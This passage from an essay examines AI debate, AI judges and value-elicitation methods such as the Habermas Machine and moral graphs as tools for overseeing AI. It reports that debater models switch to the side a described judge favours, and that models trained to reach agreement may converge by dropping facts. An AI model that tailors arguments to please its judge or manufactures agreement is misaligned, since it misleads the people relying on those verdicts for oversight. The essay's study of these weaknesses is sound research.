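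The sceptics were also nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges at the start, which suggests that many of the claims didn't divide the two groups. For example, one claim was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus, and a person can distrust vaccines without having an opinion about that. So the experiment is good evidence that debate helps people with strong views on a subject, but weaker evidence that it can change those views. The 2026 experiment on technology tested mistaken beliefs more directly.

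The researchers tested climate claims only on AI judges. They tested COVID-19 claims on people and on AI judges told to play those people, each given one participant's age, politics and beliefs about the pandemic. After a debate, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. The researchers see this as promising for oversight, and it may be for factual questions.

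On a question of value, however, a developer would need the imitation to give the same answer as the person, and it did this poorly. The AI judges with personas agreed with the people they were imitating 66.1% of the time. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. An AI judge with no persona agreed with the people slightly more often, at 67.9%. Describing a person to the model seems to have made it better at judging facts but done little or nothing to make it answer more like that person.

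### Debates with no agreed answer

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models 300 questions, five times each, and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then dropped every question on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed, leaving 145. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

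Before some debates, a model read a description of the judge and then chose which side to defend. The judge's supposed opinions conflicted with the model's own. Models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely switched when they had no description. In the original debate game, debaters also choose their own answers, so two debaters who know the judge's leanings may both want to defend the answer the judge favours. The judge would then hear no case for the other side.

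Models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge is also a language model and may share many of the debaters' opinions. If it already favours the side that most models believe, that side will win whether or not the speaker is sincere.

The judge's consistency fits this explanation. Across repeated exchanges on the same question, it picked the same side 77.7% of the time in consultancy, 85.9% in debates where the speakers took turns, and 84.5% in debates where they spoke simultaneously. If these figures are the share of verdicts for the side it picked more often, a judge who tossed a coin would score about 64%, 61% and 58%, because one side usually gets more than half of a small number of tosses. The judge scored well above that in all three formats.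 Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments by the same debater and usually rated those *against* the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. So the higher-rated arguments often belonged to the side that lost more.

A fairer test of sincerity would compare how often the same side of the same question wins when argued by a model that believes it and by an equally skilled model that doesn't.

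When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage in all but one pairing of models. Having the last word is an obvious explanation, and the choice of sides may also have contributed. When the model that chose its side also spoke first, it often took a side it didn't believe in to please the judge, and left the more popular side to its opponent. But the researchers had told the actual judge to be objective, not to play the person they had described to the debaters.

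Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, looked at whether AI models recognise that a question is open. They collected about 900 questions on which people disagree or science has no answer. One asked whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Another asked whether a patient should undergo a procedure that would paralyse them but save four others from paralysis. Five models did three jobs:

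- As answerers, they could agree, disagree or say that the matter was debatable.
- As judges, they compared or scored two prepared answers and could call a tie.
- In debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or called a tie.

Models were generally most neutral when answering questions and took sides much more often when judging, especially when they compared two answers directly. Nearly every model was also less neutral after a debate on moral dilemmas, controversial issues and matters of taste than when it answered without one. Exceptions included the smallest Llama model, which became more neutral after debates about social norms.

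The change of task explains some of this. A person can think a question is debatable and still think one speaker argued better, and a debate judge has to report who argued better. But training doesn't distinguish between these two opinions. If the judge regularly favors one side of a question that splits people evenly, the model learns to give that side's answer. Where Radharapu and colleagues had data on how people answered, the more decisive AI judges matched the spread of human opinion less well.

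They also found that changing the debaters hardly changed how often a given judge called a tie, and concluded from this that judges stick to their initial stance. A count of ties can't establish that, because different debaters could change who wins without changing the number of ties. The repeated verdicts that Carro and colleagues collected are better evidence for the same conclusion.

### Statements that a group can endorse

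Instead of asking a judge to choose between two positions, a system can try to write one that everybody will accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built such a system at Google DeepMind and called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A typical group has five members and takes about 15 minutes over a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

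1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show.
3. The members rank those drafts, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
4. The system drafts revised statements in light of the criticisms, and the members rank these too.
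5. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay about the system, the simulated election did most to make the statements popular.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 groups, members compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant who had some training and was promised a bonus for popular statements. They preferred the machine's 56% of the time. In the main experiments, members rated their own positions before and after deliberation. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise is the same as if one person had done so in every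 fifth group. Agreement did not rise when people only read and rated one another's opinions, so the drafting seems to have added something beyond exposure to other views.

The Habermas Machine starts from people's opinions in their own words, whereas a debate judge can only respond to what the debaters bring up. It also lets a minority push back by criticizing the first statements. Minority members made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a matching weight in the first statements. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%.

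But the system has no opponent and no fact-checking. If Ruth's whole family has the wrong figures for the clinic, the group statement may repeat them, and nobody earns a reward for objecting. Debate also forces a choice, whereas everyone could endorse a group statement that the promise and the children's lives both matter deeply, without deciding where any of the money should go.

It is also hard to say what people mean when they endorse a statement. Participants reported no change in their views in 60% of rounds, yet in two thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own written opinion. The machine may have worded their view better than they had, or its statement may have been broad enough to include it.

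### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to record what people care about instead of their positions. They define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing, and that matter to that person for their own sake. If you are picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, you need it to be open for practical reasons, but you care about being able to talk intimately there for its own sake.

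In moral graph elicitation, participants chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, including a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If somebody offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It summarised the result on a "values card", which the participant could edit.

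Participants then read three stories by GPT-4 about someone moving from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. In Ruth's case, a story might describe a man who used to keep every promise to the letter and learned to ask what each promise was meant to protect. If most readers say he became wiser, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by their links. PageRank passes support along chains of arrows, so if people consider A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the votes for A also help D.

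A sample of 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and politics, produced a graph of 85 values linked by 100 arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought that their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. On abortion, the value most common among women who had considered having one rose in the graph's ranking as more people took part, although nobody had told the system that these women had relevant experience. The same value slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

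A moral graph gives developers much more information than a debate verdict does. The verdict "the clinic wins" doesn't show what Ruth cares about or how she would decide a different case. A values card describes what she pays attention to, the arrow records the situation in which people thought that wise, and anyone can inspect both.

Unlike debate, the graph's method has nobody to argue the other side. GPT-4 writes each story so that the change of values looks like a gain in wisdom, and nobody argues that the character has lost something. This is a kind of consultancy in which the consultant always argues for the change. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. The graph contained only one small loop, which suggests that participants' answers were coherent, but GPT-4 also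 selected which changes to write about, so the coherence may partly reflect its selection. Researchers could test the stories' influence by writing each one in both directions. If readers approve of the man who stops keeping promises to the letter and also of the man who starts, they are responding to the storytelling.

### The same verdict when the order or the debaters change

When there is no right answer to check a verdict against, consistency is the easiest thing to measure. Ruth's verdict would fail a consistency test because it depended on who spoke first.

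A high score is less informative, because training can improve consistency without improving judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model at Google DeepMind on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. They used a program to check that no action could satisfy both duties in a dilemma, so Ruth's dilemma would be excluded if an £8,000 memorial would keep her promise. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, compared every pair in both orders, and was then trained on its own preferences. None of the arguments was a reply to another, so this was not a full debate.

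The researchers then tested the model on new material. They also tried giving the untrained model four example answers to imitate:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
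| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

Training cut the share of verdicts that depended on order by more than half, but the model was about as likely as before to side with the person telling the story. It had learned to sound decisive, using "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often. The four examples made it even more consistent, but also far more likely to accept the user's framing.

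The evidence that the model's moral judgement did not improve is less direct. Choosing the moral of a fable is closer to reading comprehension than to deciding what to do, and accepting a user's framing is sometimes reasonable. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also trained a single small model, once per setting. They showed that consistency can rise without moral judgement improving, but not how often this happens. Consistency also didn't improve on every task. When the model compared arguments written by people, their order affected its verdict in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

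A judge who always chooses the memorial can be perfectly consistent without listening to anyone. The AI judge in the 2025 debates may have been somewhat like this. Researchers could detect such a judge by changing something that ought to matter. Suppose Ruth finds a letter in which her brother released her from the promise. A judge who was relying on the promise should now reconsider. But a judge could respond correctly to the letter, ignore the order of speaking, and still give promises to the dead far too much weight.

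### Endorsement weeks later

A verdict that a judge still supports after a month is less likely to have come from a passing mood or clever phrasing. Tessler and colleagues measured opinions immediately before and after deliberation, so their results don't show whether the new agreement lasted.

Some effects of talking to an AI model seem to fade. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults completed three rounds, each time reading a dilemma, writing advice and filling in a questionnaire about their values. In the middle round, most talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing, while a comparison group read a fixed AI-written reply. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. A developer who recorded Ruth's verdict straight after such a conversation might therefore train a model on a preference she would hold only briefly.

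To test whether debate leads people to verdicts they keep endorsing, researchers need a comparison group that answers without a debate, because some people change their minds anyway and others never do. If 80 out of 100 people stand by a verdict a month after a debate, that is little evidence about the debate's effect if just as many would have stood by an answer they gave without one.

People can also keep endorsing a mistake. If a debater convinces Ruth with a false story about the clinic, she may forget the story but keep her low opinion of the clinic. Once she has paid for the memorial, she has a strong reason not to regret it, and a month gives her plenty of time to find new arguments for her choice. If she keeps consulting the same AI adviser, her later endorsement isn't independent of the first exchange.

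The test can also reject a good verdict, because Ruth may have understood an argument when she gave her verdict but be unable to reconstruct it a month later. Researchers could show her the transcript again, but that would expose her to the same persuasion as well as the same reasons.

### Agreement among varied judges

If people with different backgrounds reach the same verdict, one judge's quirks are less likely to explain it. Tessler and colleagues found something like this in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population, who met for three weekly sessions. On five of nine questions, they found some evidence that opinions moved in a common direction across the groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39% to 51%.

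All the groups used the same machine, so a slant in its statements could also have moved them in the same direction. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of the statements they saw leaned that way. They found no clear link (p = 0.15), which makes a strong slant less likely but doesn't rule out a mild one.

Vague statements also win agreement easily. Klingefjord and colleagues quote a principle that won broad support in an earlier public consultation on how AI should behave: "The AI should always do the right thing." People who disagree about abortion or promises can all vote for that. Agreement therefore counts for more when a statement rules something out, and researchers can check whether it does by asking the people who endorsed it to apply it to a specific case.

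Training models to reach agreement gives them an incentive to reach it by any available means. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), models trained to work through value conflicts, and AI judges assessed whether they had reached agreement. The paper used different judges for training and evaluation but still warns that the judges' assumptions may shape the results. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) describes how facts drop out and positions become more alike when AI models deliberate together. A panel of models could therefore agree because its members had stopped mentioning the reasons to disagree. *KITA AI* (2026), a system in which AI agents deliberate about public policy, instead treats a failure to converge as a result worth reporting, which may be the more accurate answer to a question like Ruth's.

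Even sincere and specific agreement can be wrong if everyone has the same prejudice. Suppose every employer on a panel has the bias against African American-sounding names found in the résumé study. The panel may give the same verdict whichever argument comes first and whoever debates, stand by it a month later, and agree across ages, regions and political parties. Researchers could still expose the prejudice by changing only the name on an application, as in that study. They can't do this for a bias that nobody recognises, because they don't know which detail to change. For example, nearly everyone might give promises to the dead too much weight, or too little.
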